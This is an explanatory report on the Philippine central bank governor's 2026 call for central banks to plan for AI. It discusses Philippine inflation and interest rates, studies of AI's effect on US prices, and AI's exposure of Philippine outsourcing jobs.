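# The Philippine central bank's call on central banks to plan for AI, and what acting on it involves

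## What the Philippine central bank said in Bangkok

In November 2026 Philippine news outlets reported that Eli Remolona, governor of the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP), had urged central banks to take artificial intelligence (AI) into account. The BSP is the Philippine central bank. It issues the country's currency, sets the short-term interest rate on which most other rates are based, and supervises the banks. Its main task, like that of most central banks, is price stability, meaning low and steady inflation. AI could affect inflation by changing how much an economy can produce, what workers earn and how much companies invest. It could also unsettle financial markets.

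### The meetings and the statement

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which finances development, hold joint annual meetings for finance ministers and central bankers. The 2026 meetings ran from 12 to 18 October in Bangkok and drew more than 15,000 delegates, according to Xinhua's *Thailand highlights sustainable growth model at 2026 IMF-World Bank meetings* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, told the plenary session that "two big opposing forces" were acting on the world economy, with energy shocks holding growth back and investment in AI pushing it up. The IMF still expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026, the same as a year before, but Georgieva warned that countries' prospects were diverging. Growth forecasts were being raised for technology leaders such as the United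 States, China and India, and cut severely for economies hit by conflict and persistent inflation, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok* (2026).

Remolona led a BSP delegation that included Deputy Governor Zeno Ronald Abenoja, Senior Assistant Governor Edna Villa and Jose Querubin of the Monetary Board, which sets the interest rate. *BSP urges central banks to factor AI into policy decisions* (Virata, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they did. According to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026), Remolona also sat on a panel about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on 14 October, alongside officials from the IMF, Japan's finance ministry and the Asian Development Bank. The Reuters story on that panel, published by Interaksyon as *Asia must guard against another financial crisis, central bank chief says* (2026), led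 with his warning against a repeat of the 1997 Asian financial crisis.

Virata does not give the day or session in which Remolona spoke about AI. Remolona began by saying that price stability remains the core task of a central bank. He said uncertainty was growing and technology, including AI, was changing quickly, so central banks needed to "consider a wider range of scenarios" and think more strategically about where Southeast Asia is heading. The regional emphasis fits the Philippines' role as ASEAN chair in 2026.

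The delegation also discussed what AI might do for productivity, innovation and financial inclusion, or access to accounts, payments and credit for people who lack them. The officials stressed that countries would need to invest in digital infrastructure and skills, and have safeguards against new risks.

All this became public on 5 November, 18 days after the meetings closed. Virata's report and Newsbytes.PH's *BSP* (2026) appeared that morning with the same quotation and list of topics and a photograph from the BSP, which suggests that both drew on a single press release. The BSP routinely issues such summaries. It issued one on 7 May about the IMF's spring meetings in April, according to Daily Guardian's *BSP chief highlights resilience at IMF meetings* (2026), and SunStar's *BSP joins 2025 IMF-WBG meetings* (2025) covers the 2025 meetings in the same format. The remark on AI therefore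 carries less weight than a policy speech or a Monetary Board decision would.

### Two readings of the call

News outlets described the request differently. In Virata's headline, the BSP urges central banks to factor AI into "policy decisions". The article's search-engine summary goes further, saying that central banks should "integrate AI into monetary policy strategies". Newsbytes.PH wrote that Remolona "called for broader planning", which is closest to the quotation. Remolona mentioned AI once, as an example of fast-moving technology, and he asked for more scenarios.

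The phrase about integrating AI is ambiguous. It can mean that monetary policy must respond to AI as a change in the economy, as it does to an oil shock or an ageing workforce. It can also mean using AI to make policy, for instance to forecast inflation or to read thousands of company reports. A central bank could do either without the other. It could run all its forecasts on machine learning and have no considered view on whether AI was raising productivity or wages in the country, which it would have to judge even if it used no AI itself.

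Remolona's words fit the reading of AI as a change in the economy. The delegation's topics fit it too, since productivity, skills and inclusion concern the country and not the BSP's working methods. The BSP is also interested in AI as a tool. A year earlier, its officials had spoken of adopting new analytical technology, as *Philippine inflation eases, but central bank still on guard* (Chiu, 2025) reported. But nothing in the Bangkok quotation refers to AI as a tool.

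An earlier speech helps to explain why Remolona would ask for scenarios. At the BSP's anniversary in July 2025, he compared Goldman Sachs's expectation that AI would significantly boost output with the contrasting view of the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, and concluded that expectations about AI were still evolving (Remolona, 2025, *Digital, sustainable, inclusive*). When such prominent forecasters disagree so widely, it is risky to base a plan on only one of their forecasts.

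Neither Virata nor Newsbytes.PH reported a policy instrument, a deadline or a commitment. In the remarks they quoted, Remolona did not say which scenarios he had in mind, who should build them or how central banks should use them when setting interest rates. The BSP did not promise to publish any scenarios of its own.

### How a central bank steers inflation

Central banks influence prices in shops indirectly. They set the interest rate on very short loans, called the policy rate, and rely on the rest of the economy to react.

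The Philippine policy rate is the BSP's target for the reverse repurchase rate. In a reverse repurchase, the BSP borrows spare cash from banks for a short time, paying them interest and giving them government securities as collateral. The BSP's rates on overnight deposits and overnight loans form a band around the target. When it raised the target to 4.75% in June 2026, it set the deposit rate at 4.25% and the loan rate at 5.25%, according to Context.ph's *BSP raises key policy rate by 25 basis points to curb inflation*. Banks have no reason to lend to each other for less than the BSP pays or to borrow from each other for more than it charges, so overnight rates between banks tend to stay inside the band.

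Banks that pay more for funds charge more for mortgages and business loans. Households and companies then borrow and spend less, and sellers facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. Higher rates also tend to attract foreign money, which supports the peso and makes imports cheaper. Workers and companies that trust inflation to come down ask for smaller increases in wages and prices. These effects often take a year or more, so a central bank has to set its rate based on the inflation it expects rather than current inflation.

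To judge whether the rate is right, economists use several quantities that nobody can observe directly.

**Potential output** is the most an economy can keep producing without pushing up inflation. It depends on the number of workers, their equipment and productivity.

**The output gap** is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential output:

output gap = 100 × (actual output − potential output) / potential output

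If potential output is 100 and actual output is 98, the output gap is −2%. Workers and machines stand idle, and companies find it hard to raise prices. A positive gap means the economy is producing more than it can sustain, and inflation tends to rise. The gap compares levels of output, not growth rates. AI could raise potential output before the statistics show it. If potential output in the example had risen to 102 unnoticed, the true gap would be almost −4%, and a central bank that still believed it was −2% would keep its interest rate too high.

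**The neutral rate**, often written r\*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Subtracting expected inflation from the policy rate makes the two comparable. For example, a policy rate of 5.5% with expected inflation of 6% is a real rate of −0.5%, which is below most estimates of r\* even though 5.5% sounds high. The BSP makes limited use of r\*. MUFG Research noted in December 2025 that the BSP relied more on the output gap, its inflation and growth projections, and the Monetary Board's judgement.

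How much weight each of these has had in practice is a question for statistics. AMRO's *Assessing the BSP’s Policy Rate Decisions* (2025), a study by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, a regional monitoring body, fitted a Taylor rule to quarterly data from 2005 to mid-2025. A Taylor rule is a formula that relates the policy rate to inflation and the output gap. In simplified form, the long-run result was:

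policy rate = constant + 1.3 × (inflation − target) + 0.1 × output gap

When inflation stayed one percentage point above target, the BSP eventually raised its rate by about 1.3 points. Because the rate rose by more than inflation, the real rate rose too. AMRO found almost no response to the output gap, and the estimate was not statistically different from zero. BSP officials say they watch the output gap closely, but inflation explains most of their rate decisions over these twenty years.

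Such a rule works best against a demand shock, an unexpected change in how much people want to buy. Too much demand raises both output and inflation, and a higher interest rate brings both down. A supply shock, such as a jump in the cost of oil, raises prices and lowers output. A higher rate then reduces inflation only by weakening the economy further. Many central banks tolerate the first rise in prices and act against second-round effects, which occur when workers and companies build the higher prices into wages and the prices of other goods.

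**Financial stability**, a separate aim, means that banks, markets and payment systems keep working through losses or disruption. Central banks pursue it mainly through supervision and capital requirements. Interest rates also affect it, because a rise that cools inflation makes it harder for borrowers to repay.

### Inflation, growth and interest rates in the Philippines in 2026

The BSP made its remark about AI during a period of severe inflation, which its officials attributed to causes other than AI.

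The BSP aims for inflation of 3%, within a range of 2% to 4%. Inflation was 2.0% in January (Daily Tribune, 2026), and on 11 February Remolona told a meeting of managers that price stability was a mandate "we have achieved" (Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, 2026). At the end of that month, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Energy costs rose sharply, and Philippine inflation went from 2.4% in February to 4.1% in March (Newswav, *BSP hikes key rates to combat inflation*, 2026). Food prices rose too, partly because much of the country's fertilizer comes from oil, as Remolona pointed out in Metrobank's *BSP says it can still take monetary action amid looming inflation risks*.

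At first the BSP left its policy rate unchanged. In April, Remolona said the country was facing a global supply shock and that "there was very little we could do about that", according to The Manila Times' *BSP in ‘wait and see’ mode* (2026). Later that month the Monetary Board raised the rate by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). It did the same in June to keep expectations anchored and limit second-round effects, according to Interaksyon's *BSP raises policy rate by 25 basis points, as expected* (2026). Central Banking's *Philippines tightens policy as inflation fight continues* (2026) reports that after another rise on 27 August, analysts thought the BSP had finished raising rates. Inflation then reached 7.2% in September. On 22 October, four days after the Bangkok meetings ended, the Board raised the rate by 50 basis points, more than economists expected. Interaksyon's *BSP delivers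 larger-than-expected 50 bps hike to combat inflation* (2026) cites oil and El Niño as the reasons for a higher forecast. The increases in 2026 totalled 125 basis points and brought the policy rate to 5.5%.

This was mild by the standard of AMRO's formula. September's inflation was 4.2 points above target, and a rise of 1.3 points in the rate for each of those points would eventually put it about 5.5 points higher than if inflation were on target. But the formula reflects average behaviour over two decades and does not distinguish between inflation caused by a surge in demand and inflation caused by a shortage of oil.

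The BSP had to revise its forecasts substantially during the year. *BSP signals rate cuts still distant amid high inflation* (Cigaral, 2026) reports the latest ones, which include a fall in inflation to 3.3% in 2028.

| Forecast made in | Average inflation in 2026 | Average inflation in 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.2% | 3.0% | Daily Tribune |
| February 2026 | 3.6% | 3.2% | Daily Tribune |
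| March 2026 | 5.1% | 3.8% | Newswav |
| April 2026 | 6.3% | 4.3% | Newswav |
| October 2026 | 6.1% | 6.0% | Cigaral |

The forecast for 2026 almost doubled between December and April because of a war. The 2027 forecast doubled over a longer period, as the BSP came to expect the inflation to last. These revisions are probably the best argument for the "wider range of scenarios", and they have more to do with oil than with AI. Cigaral reported that the risks Remolona was naming in early November were oil prices, sharp wage increases, a weak peso and damage to food supplies from El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the Philippines. Georgieva had said in Bangkok that Filipinos were calling this one "Godzilla El Niño", according to ThaiPublica.

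Growth was also weak. It was 4.4% in 2025 (AMRO, 2026), then slowed to 2.8%, 2.3% and 2.1% in the first three quarters of 2026. The third-quarter rate was the slowest in over 16 years outside the pandemic, according to Cigaral (2026) in *Bangko Sentral rate-hiking run seen extending into 2027*. Oil explains part of the slowdown, and the rest is domestic. After a corruption scandal over flood-control projects, the government tightened its checks on spending and public construction fell sharply. Remolona put the drop at 30% in the second quarter and 15% in the third in an interview with Magsaysay (2026), *Remolona sees higher odds of December rate hike*. In April he had told BusinessWorld (*Remolona*, 2026) that he expected a wider negative output gap. He has since said that further rate increases become less likely if the gap widens.

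Inflation rose to 7.8% in October, which the statistics agency reported on 5 November, the day the statement on AI appeared. It fell to 7.4% in November, below the 7.7% that economists had expected, according to Interaksyon's *Philippine annual inflation at 7.4% in November, below expectation* (2026). Transport costs account for about two thirds of the fall. Core inflation, which leaves out volatile food and energy prices, stayed at 5.4%, a sign that the rise in prices has spread. The poorest 30% of households face inflation of 9.1%, because they spend more of their income on basic goods. 黃 (2026) reports these details in *菲律賓通膨降至7.4% 央行仍可能升息* and adds that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has cut its forecast for Philippine growth in 2026 from 3.2% to 2.5%.

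The Monetary Board next decides on interest rates on 17 December. Remolona said on 2 December that a rate increase was "more likely", especially if November's inflation came in near the top of the BSP's forecast range of 7.2% to 8.2%. Inflation came in near the bottom of that range. Barclays has since halved the increase it expects to 25 basis points, 黃 reports, while Standard Chartered's economist argues that one month's data is not enough to conclude that the threat has passed. Deutsche Bank's economist had expected in late November that the Board would wait until February.

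## Judging whether AI is raising or lowering inflation

The BSP blamed the inflation of 2026 mainly on oil and food. Officials at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), cite similar causes and add AI. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May, said on 16 October that central bankers had to recognise the surge in AI spending as a shock. He was speaking at the same Bangkok meetings that Remolona attended. The shock was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", Warsh said, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). But he expects AI to bring inflation down in the end, as Levin points out in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (2026). Both views can be right, because AI affects prices in several ways and at different speeds.

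### How AI pushes prices up and down

AI models run in data centres, large buildings full of computers. The companies building them need chips, copper, steel and construction workers all at once, and then a great deal of electricity to run them. Suppliers cannot expand as fast as orders arrive, so prices rise. For example, AI companies buy a fast type of memory chip called high-bandwidth memory. Levin explains that making it uses up much of the silicon that would normally go into ordinary memory for personal devices. This makes laptops more expensive, even for families that never use AI.

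The boom also raises demand in general, partly through the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. In Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that Americans spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. McKay says this would add consumption worth 0.5% to 1% of GDP each year.

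Expectations can have a similar effect before anyone is richer. *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026; also posted by the St. Louis Fed) studies this with a model of the US economy in which households and companies learn that productivity will be much higher four quarters later. Households spend some of their expected pay rise now, and companies invest now (Fortune, 2026). The extra output does not exist yet, so inflation rises. It rises further, and for longer, if the central bank accommodates the boom.

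McKay doubts that many households behave this way, because few people connect a richer economy with a rise in their own income. Horwich adds that Americans are not saving more out of fear for their jobs, since the US saving rate is near a historic low. But people would also save little if they expected to be richer, so the low rate does not settle whether they do.

Higher productivity, by contrast, pushes inflation down. A company that needs fewer hours for the same work has lower costs, and competition pushes it to pass some of the saving on to customers. Potential output also rises, so the economy can grow faster without overheating. AI can also hold prices down if workers who lose their jobs to it spend less.

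US data up to the end of 2025 showed little sign of the productivity gain. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, had grown by 1.11% a year since ChatGPT appeared, compared with a historical average of 1.23%. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan report that it grew by only 0.32% in the last four quarters of that period. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but companies need time to reorganise around a new technology. McKay says electricity and computers took decades to show their full effect.

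AI also changes how companies set prices. Shops that use pricing software can change thousands of prices in a day. Large retailers can then respond quickly to a change in fuel costs or the exchange rate, which can amplify the effect of such shocks on inflation, according to *Artificial intelligence and central banks* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang is a representative for Asia and the Pacific at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Faster pricing may also shorten the delay between a change in interest rates and its effect on inflation, which would help a central bank.

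Pricing software may also raise profit margins by estimating what each group of customers is willing to pay. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) cites a study by Adams and colleagues (2025), which found that companies adopting AI pricing tools increased their margins faster than others. Wider margins mainly raise the level of prices, so they add to inflation only while margins are widening.

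### The BIS model and the role of expectations

The most detailed early attempt to combine these forces was a BIS paper, *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). It models the US economy as many industries, each of which has its own productivity, buys inputs from the others and has some power over its prices. Households work, consume and save, and the central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule.

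To decide how much AI helps each industry, the economists used an existing index based on a survey. Respondents judged whether each of ten uses of AI, such as translation or image recognition, could help with each of 52 workplace abilities. An occupation's exposure is the average across the abilities it needs, and an industry's exposure is the average across its occupations. Finance, insurance and companies that manage other companies score highest, while farming and transport score lowest.

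The model represents AI as ten years of faster productivity growth, with larger gains in industries more exposed to AI. The economists ran the model under two assumptions about what people expect.

In one version, nobody expects the gains. Companies produce more each year, but households spend more only as the extra income arrives. Supply grows faster than demand, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts its policy rate. Later, higher incomes and investment push demand up, inflation rises moderately, and the rate ends up higher than it started.

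In the other version, households know from the beginning that they will be richer. They immediately consume more, when productivity has hardly risen, so inflation goes up. Investment takes longer to pick up because consumption is using the resources. The economy ends up in the same place in both versions, with higher output.

Which industries benefit also matters. For the same overall gain in productivity, output grows twice as much when AI helps industries that make consumer goods as when it helps those that make investment goods, according to the abstract of *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*.

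Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, thought AI was more likely to lower inflation at first than to raise it, judging from earlier technologies such as electricity. Two of them and two other colleagues later found in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effects on demand were already large, while the size and timing of the productivity gains remained uncertain. They now think AI could raise inflation first and lower it later.

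The model's mechanism has held up better than its forecast. The forecast probably went wrong because AI enters the model only as higher productivity, without companies first having to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and compete for scarce chips. Later models include that stage. Melina and Villa (2025), whose work Abo-Zaid reviews, found that investment in AI and other information technology can raise output and inflation together. Aldasoro and Gambacorta's 2026 paper also weakens the distinction between the two versions. Even if households expect nothing from AI, investors may, and the resulting rise in share prices leads shareholders to spend more.

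Studies of individual industries disagree. Borowski and colleagues (2025) found that European industries that had adopted more AI had lower producer-price inflation, which is evidence that AI is already cutting costs there. In the United States, Abo-Zaid found that after late 2022, prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose work is more exposed to AI. An industry can be exposed to AI without using much of it, so the European study, which measures adoption, is more relevant to how AI affects the costs of companies that adopt it.

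### US prices in 2026

Companies have spent the most on AI in the United States, which also publishes detailed price data. Businesses buy most of the equipment, so the effect is clearest in producer prices, the prices companies charge for what they make. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) lists several records. Consumer prices followed, as *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Associated Press, 2026) shows for October.

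| US price | Increase | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electronic components (producer price) | 26.0% | Year to April 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Application software (producer price) | 8.5% | Year to May 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Software and accessories (consumer price) | 14.5% | Year to May 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Computers and related equipment (consumer price) | 9.7% | Year to September 2026 | Levin |
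| Electricity (consumer price) | 0.9% | September to October 2026 | Associated Press |
| Petrol (consumer price) | More than 37% | Year to October 2026 | Associated Press |

The increase in chip prices was the largest since records began in 1984. Computers had been getting cheaper for years before 2026. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. In the week those figures came out, several Fed officials said they were concerned that data centre construction was adding to inflation. Warsh gave a speech on AI a few days later and did not mention inflation.

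The software figure is less reliable than the others. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines why this price rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026, after falling by about 5% a year for decades. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was measuring the category with a price series that includes flash drives, which are not part of the category. Flash drive prices had risen about 70% since November, largely because data centres need the same memory. Statisticians also made no explicit adjustment for quality. If a spreadsheet program costs more but now includes an AI assistant, part of the increase pays for a better product. Barbarino and colleagues estimated that correcting for the flash drives and, under one of their assumptions, for quality would remove well over half of the rise.

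Measured inflation also depends on the choice of price index. Software makes up 1.2% of core spending in the BEA's index, which the Fed uses for its target, and only 0.035% in the core consumer price index. The same jump in software prices therefore counts more than thirty times as much in the BEA's index. In August the BEA (2026) announced a new software measure that combines three price series, including one for game software and one for hosting services.

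### Is the effect small or temporary?

A simple calculation supports the view that AI has little effect on inflation. Computers and related devices make up 0.301% of the US consumer price index and petrol about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research. Multiplying each weight by the year's price increase gives roughly 0.03 percentage points of inflation from computers and 1.5 points from petrol, about fifty times as much.

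But this calculation leaves out the other products affected and the general rise in demand. In *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation*, Shenfeld and Lao (2026), economists at the bank CIBC, tried to include both. They measured how far the contributions of computers, software and electricity to inflation exceeded their 1991 to 2019 averages, which gave about 0.3 points. They then estimated that AI spending and stock gains had raised the US output gap by 1.3 points in 2026. Assuming that each point of output gap adds 0.1 points to inflation, they added another 0.13 points. The total was about 0.4 points in 2026, up from 0.1 in 2024.

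The BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index* (2026) shows US inflation of 4.1% in May and 3.7% in June. An AI effect of 0.4 points would account for about a fifth of the excess over the Fed's 2% target. That estimate is probably too high, because the method attributes every unusual price rise in these categories to AI, although tariffs also raised electronics prices, and because it uses software prices that the BEA has since decided to replace.

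Other estimates are similar. Abo-Zaid built an index of AI activity from patents, investment, data centres and the stock of AI equipment, and compared it with inflation from 2007 to 2025. AI accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of inflation a year on average, and for a larger amount in recent years. The figure was close to 1 point with a measure based only on the services of AI equipment, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure used. Inflation may also have risen alongside AI for other reasons, such as the pandemic.

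*Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, by Kay, Kilian and Taylor, avoids that problem for electricity by modelling US power plants and data centres hour by hour. Higher demand forces grids to use more expensive plants, which raises wholesale prices. Wholesale power makes up about half of a household's bill, so the bill rises by about half as much in percentage terms. In the paper's plausible scenarios, data centres add 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points to US inflation in 2026 and 0.04 to 0.13 points in 2030. If every proposed data centre opened and ran at full capacity, they would add 1.02 points in 2030, but the economists consider this highly implausible.

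The effect in the United States is therefore likely to be a few tenths of a percentage point, which is too large for the Fed to ignore but much smaller than the effect of oil.

Whether it is temporary depends on the difference between high prices and rising prices. Take a hypothetical group of electronic goods with a weight of 3% in a country's price index. If their prices rise by 15%, they add 0.45 percentage points to inflation:

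0.03 × 15% = 0.45 points

Inflation stays 0.45 points higher for a year. After that, the goods add nothing to inflation even though they are still expensive, because statisticians are comparing one high price with another. If a new chip factory later brings the prices back down, the goods subtract about 0.45 points from inflation for a year.

The effect can last longer if wages and expectations also rise. Suppose workers ask for higher pay because their cost of living has gone up, and companies raise the other 97% of prices 0.3 points faster than they otherwise would. That adds about 0.3 points to inflation in the second year, when the electronics themselves add nothing, and the extra inflation can continue for as long as people expect it to.

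The direct effect will probably fade. Levin reports that new memory factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028. Shenfeld and Lao point out that even if the largest technology companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the increase over 2026 would be smaller than the increase the economy has just absorbed. Inflation responds to the increase in spending, so the pressure could ease while spending is still at a record.

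McKay is less sure that central banks can treat AI like a tariff or an oil shock, because construction could continue for years. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in July that monetary policy would have to respond to a sustained boost to demand, according to Capital Brief. Higher phone prices could also affect inflation expectations by more than their small weight in the price index suggests, because people notice the prices of things they use every day. "Phones are the new milk," the business professor Eric Johnson said in CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* (2026), meaning that phone prices now shape how people judge the cost of living.

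A central bank can therefore reasonably treat the first rise in electronics prices as temporary, but it should check for second-round effects. This is harder when inflation is already high for other reasons, as it is in the United States and the Philippines.

### How to make the judgement

No central bank has a standard procedure for this, but the US studies suggest one.

1. Begin with the prices of equipment. Import and producer prices for memory chips, processors, computers and electrical switchgear give an early warning of what shops may charge later.

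2. Follow the consumer prices that depend on them, mainly phones, computers, game consoles, software subscriptions and electricity. Compare each with its own past, as Shenfeld and Lao did:

   possible AI effect = weight × (current price change − normal price change)

Suppose a product with a weight of 2% normally gets 5% cheaper each year but now gets 10% more expensive. It adds 0.2 points to inflation, but the possible AI effect is 0.3 points, because the product would normally have subtracted 0.1 points.

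3. Take out the other causes. Import prices in dollars show whether chips have become dearer or the local currency has weakened. Tariffs need separate treatment. For electricity, the central bank should first subtract the change in fuel costs and then estimate how much of the remainder comes from data centres. Most changes in food prices and transport fares have more to do with weather and oil, and belong outside the AI estimate.

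4. Add the effect on total demand by estimating the output gap with and without AI investment and stock gains. The central bank should subtract imported equipment, because that spending raises demand abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that this makes a large difference even in the United States.

5. Look for the productivity gain separately. If AI is cutting costs, labour costs per unit of output should grow more slowly in industries that use it heavily than in similar industries that do not, and their prices should eventually do the same.

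The central bank should estimate AI's effect on inflation as a range and decide in advance what evidence would change its judgement. If it judges the effect temporary, it should expect electronics prices to level off within a year or so, and wages and unrelated prices not to rise faster. If memory prices are still climbing after new memory-chip factories open, or surveys show that households expect higher inflation for years, the judgement was wrong.

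A central bank could also wrongly conclude from strong growth that AI has raised potential output. If the growth comes from a construction boom or stock gains instead, the interest rate would be too low, as Aldasoro and Gambacorta (2026) warn. Rising labour costs per unit of output would be a sign of this error. If the central bank has instead missed a real productivity gain, inflation would keep coming in below forecast while growth held up.

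Abo-Zaid also suggests looking at output. Higher productivity and more investment both tend to raise it, so if inflation rises while activity is weak, the likelier causes are expensive inputs, wider profit margins or changes in how wages are set.

### Which effects reach the Philippines

The Philippines imports phones, computers and most of the chips inside them, so it pays world prices for them. Those prices are probably the AI effect that Filipino consumers feel most directly. AI spending is mainly a demand shock in the United States, but in the Philippines more expensive electronics act more like a supply shock, since they raise prices without increasing what Filipinos earn. A higher policy rate can make memory chips only slightly cheaper, by supporting the peso.

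The effect is likely to be small compared with the country's other problems. Even the hypothetical 0.45 points would be about a tenth of the gap between November's inflation of 7.4% and the BSP's 3% target.

Some countries gain more from expensive chips than they lose. Aldasoro and Gambacorta (2026) report that export prices have risen faster than import prices in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, while countries that import large amounts of equipment for data centres have tended to lose. Philippine factories import chips and components, assemble and test them, and export the result. Higher chip prices raise both the value of those exports and the cost of the parts, so the country gains only if the factories can charge more for their own work.

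The general rise in demand should be weaker in the Philippines than in the United States, because the wealth effects that the BIS economists describe are mostly American and, to a lesser extent, European. US data centres do not use Philippine electricity, though new data centres in the Philippines could strain the local grid. Copper and electrical equipment, however, cost more everywhere. AI could also raise Philippine inflation through the exchange rate. If AI keeps US inflation high and the Fed raises its rate further, investors have more reason to hold dollars. A weaker peso would make all imports more expensive, including oil, and could matter more than the price of phones.

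Pricing software could have a larger effect in the Philippines than its connection with AI suggests, because the country is so exposed to oil prices and the exchange rate. If large retailers and delivery companies adopt the software, changes in either would affect consumer prices sooner. The BSP would then have less time to respond before prices rose, and its forecasts would need to account for the shorter delay. Prices could also fall sooner when oil gets cheaper, if competition forces companies to pass on the saving.

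## Tracing AI's effects through the Philippine economy

AI raises the price of the phones and computers that Filipinos import, but the country is more exposed through its exports. Its biggest services export is outsourced office work, some of which AI can now do, and its biggest goods export is electronics, which the builders of data centres need. To map this exposure, a central bank can start with the foreign currency each industry earns, the number of people it employs and the tasks they do. It then has to trace how any change in those earnings affects the exchange rate, wages and prices.

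### The outsourcing industry

Information technology and business process management (IT-BPM) covers call centres, accounting, software and other services that Filipinos provide mostly to foreign companies. In 2025 the industry earned about $40.3 billion and employed 1.89 million people, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Only remittances, the money that Filipinos abroad send home, bring in more foreign currency.

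AMRO put the 2024 revenue of the outsourcing (IT-BPM) industry at 8.2% of GDP and its workforce at 3.8% of total employment. Revenue overstates the industry's contribution to GDP, which counts only the value a company adds and not what it spends on software, equipment and other inputs, but the difference is probably modest in outsourcing. AMRO's *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* (2025) traced purchases between industries with the country's 2022 input-output table and found IT-BPM among the main drivers of growth, which add more domestic value per unit of input than the average industry.

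Contact centres brought in 83% of the industry's revenue in 2024 and provided 89% of its jobs. AMRO lists data entry, customer support and parts of financial processing as routine tasks that machines can now do faster and more consistently. Its economists think work that requires empathy or cultural understanding is harder to replace. Many calls involve both kinds of work, so it is hard to say how much of a contact centre's business is safe.

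### Estimates of how many jobs are exposed

The BSP has already done some of this mapping. One of its economists, Micholo Cucio, and Tristan Hennig of the IMF produced the most detailed public estimate, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025). They scored every occupation on exposure to AI, using the same index as the BIS economists, and on complementarity, which is how likely AI is to help the worker instead of replacing them. The complementarity score reflects factors such as how much responsibility the job carries, how serious a mistake would be and how routine the work is. Scores above the median count as high.

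They then matched the scores to the official labour force survey of October 2022, which covers about 80,000 people in work.

| Exposure | Complementarity | Examples | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Managers, teachers, lawyers | 22% |
| High | Low | Customer service staff, accountants, clerks | 14% |
| Low | Not applicable | Farm workers, builders, cleaners | 64% |

The 14% are the workers AI could most easily displace. Outsourcing has a higher proportion of them than any other service industry, since 73% of its workers in the survey are contact centre clerks. But the industry employs only about 3% of the workforce, so most of the vulnerable workers are employed elsewhere, many of them as clerks in government offices.

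The scores are based on US descriptions of each job. Cucio and Hennig point out that the same job may involve more routine work in a developing country, so the real risk could be higher. They also caution that the estimate covers a single point in time and ignores retraining and new kinds of work. AI has become far more capable since they made it. High exposure does not mean that a job will disappear. They cite a 2017 study in which the International Labour Organization put 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers at high risk of automation. The industry has since grown, adding 450,000 jobs between the start of its 2022 plan and late 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*.

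In March 2026, Ma. Christina Epetia of the BSP Research Academy presented a newer study of what happened to workers, according to UP Diliman's *Labor Market Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. Epetia and Ralph Joshua Macarasig adapted the US scores by comparing the wording of task lists and checking the matches by hand. They then compared how wages and employment in each occupation changed between 2019 and 2024. Real wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but employment overall did not differ significantly. Where complementarity was low, greater exposure was associated with slower job growth and a higher risk of unemployment, according to the abstract published by the UP School of Economics (2026).

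These results are correlations, and the period they cover includes the pandemic but only about two years after ChatGPT's release. The wage result is more useful to the BSP, because a central bank that watched only employment would have missed it.

In a study by the labour department's research institute, only 6% of surveyed companies said they had reduced staff because of AI so far, according to PIDS's *AI threatens entry-level jobs, exposes PH readiness gaps*. A survey like this can miss companies that stop replacing people who leave. Some workers said AI had increased their workload because they now have to check its output.

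### What the industry reports about hiring

The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) reported that the industry's revenue rose about 5% in 2025 and employment about 4%, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). Contact centres added about 60,000 workers, bringing their total to 1.68 million. The contact centres' own association says AI is helping to create new services and types of job, as Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*.

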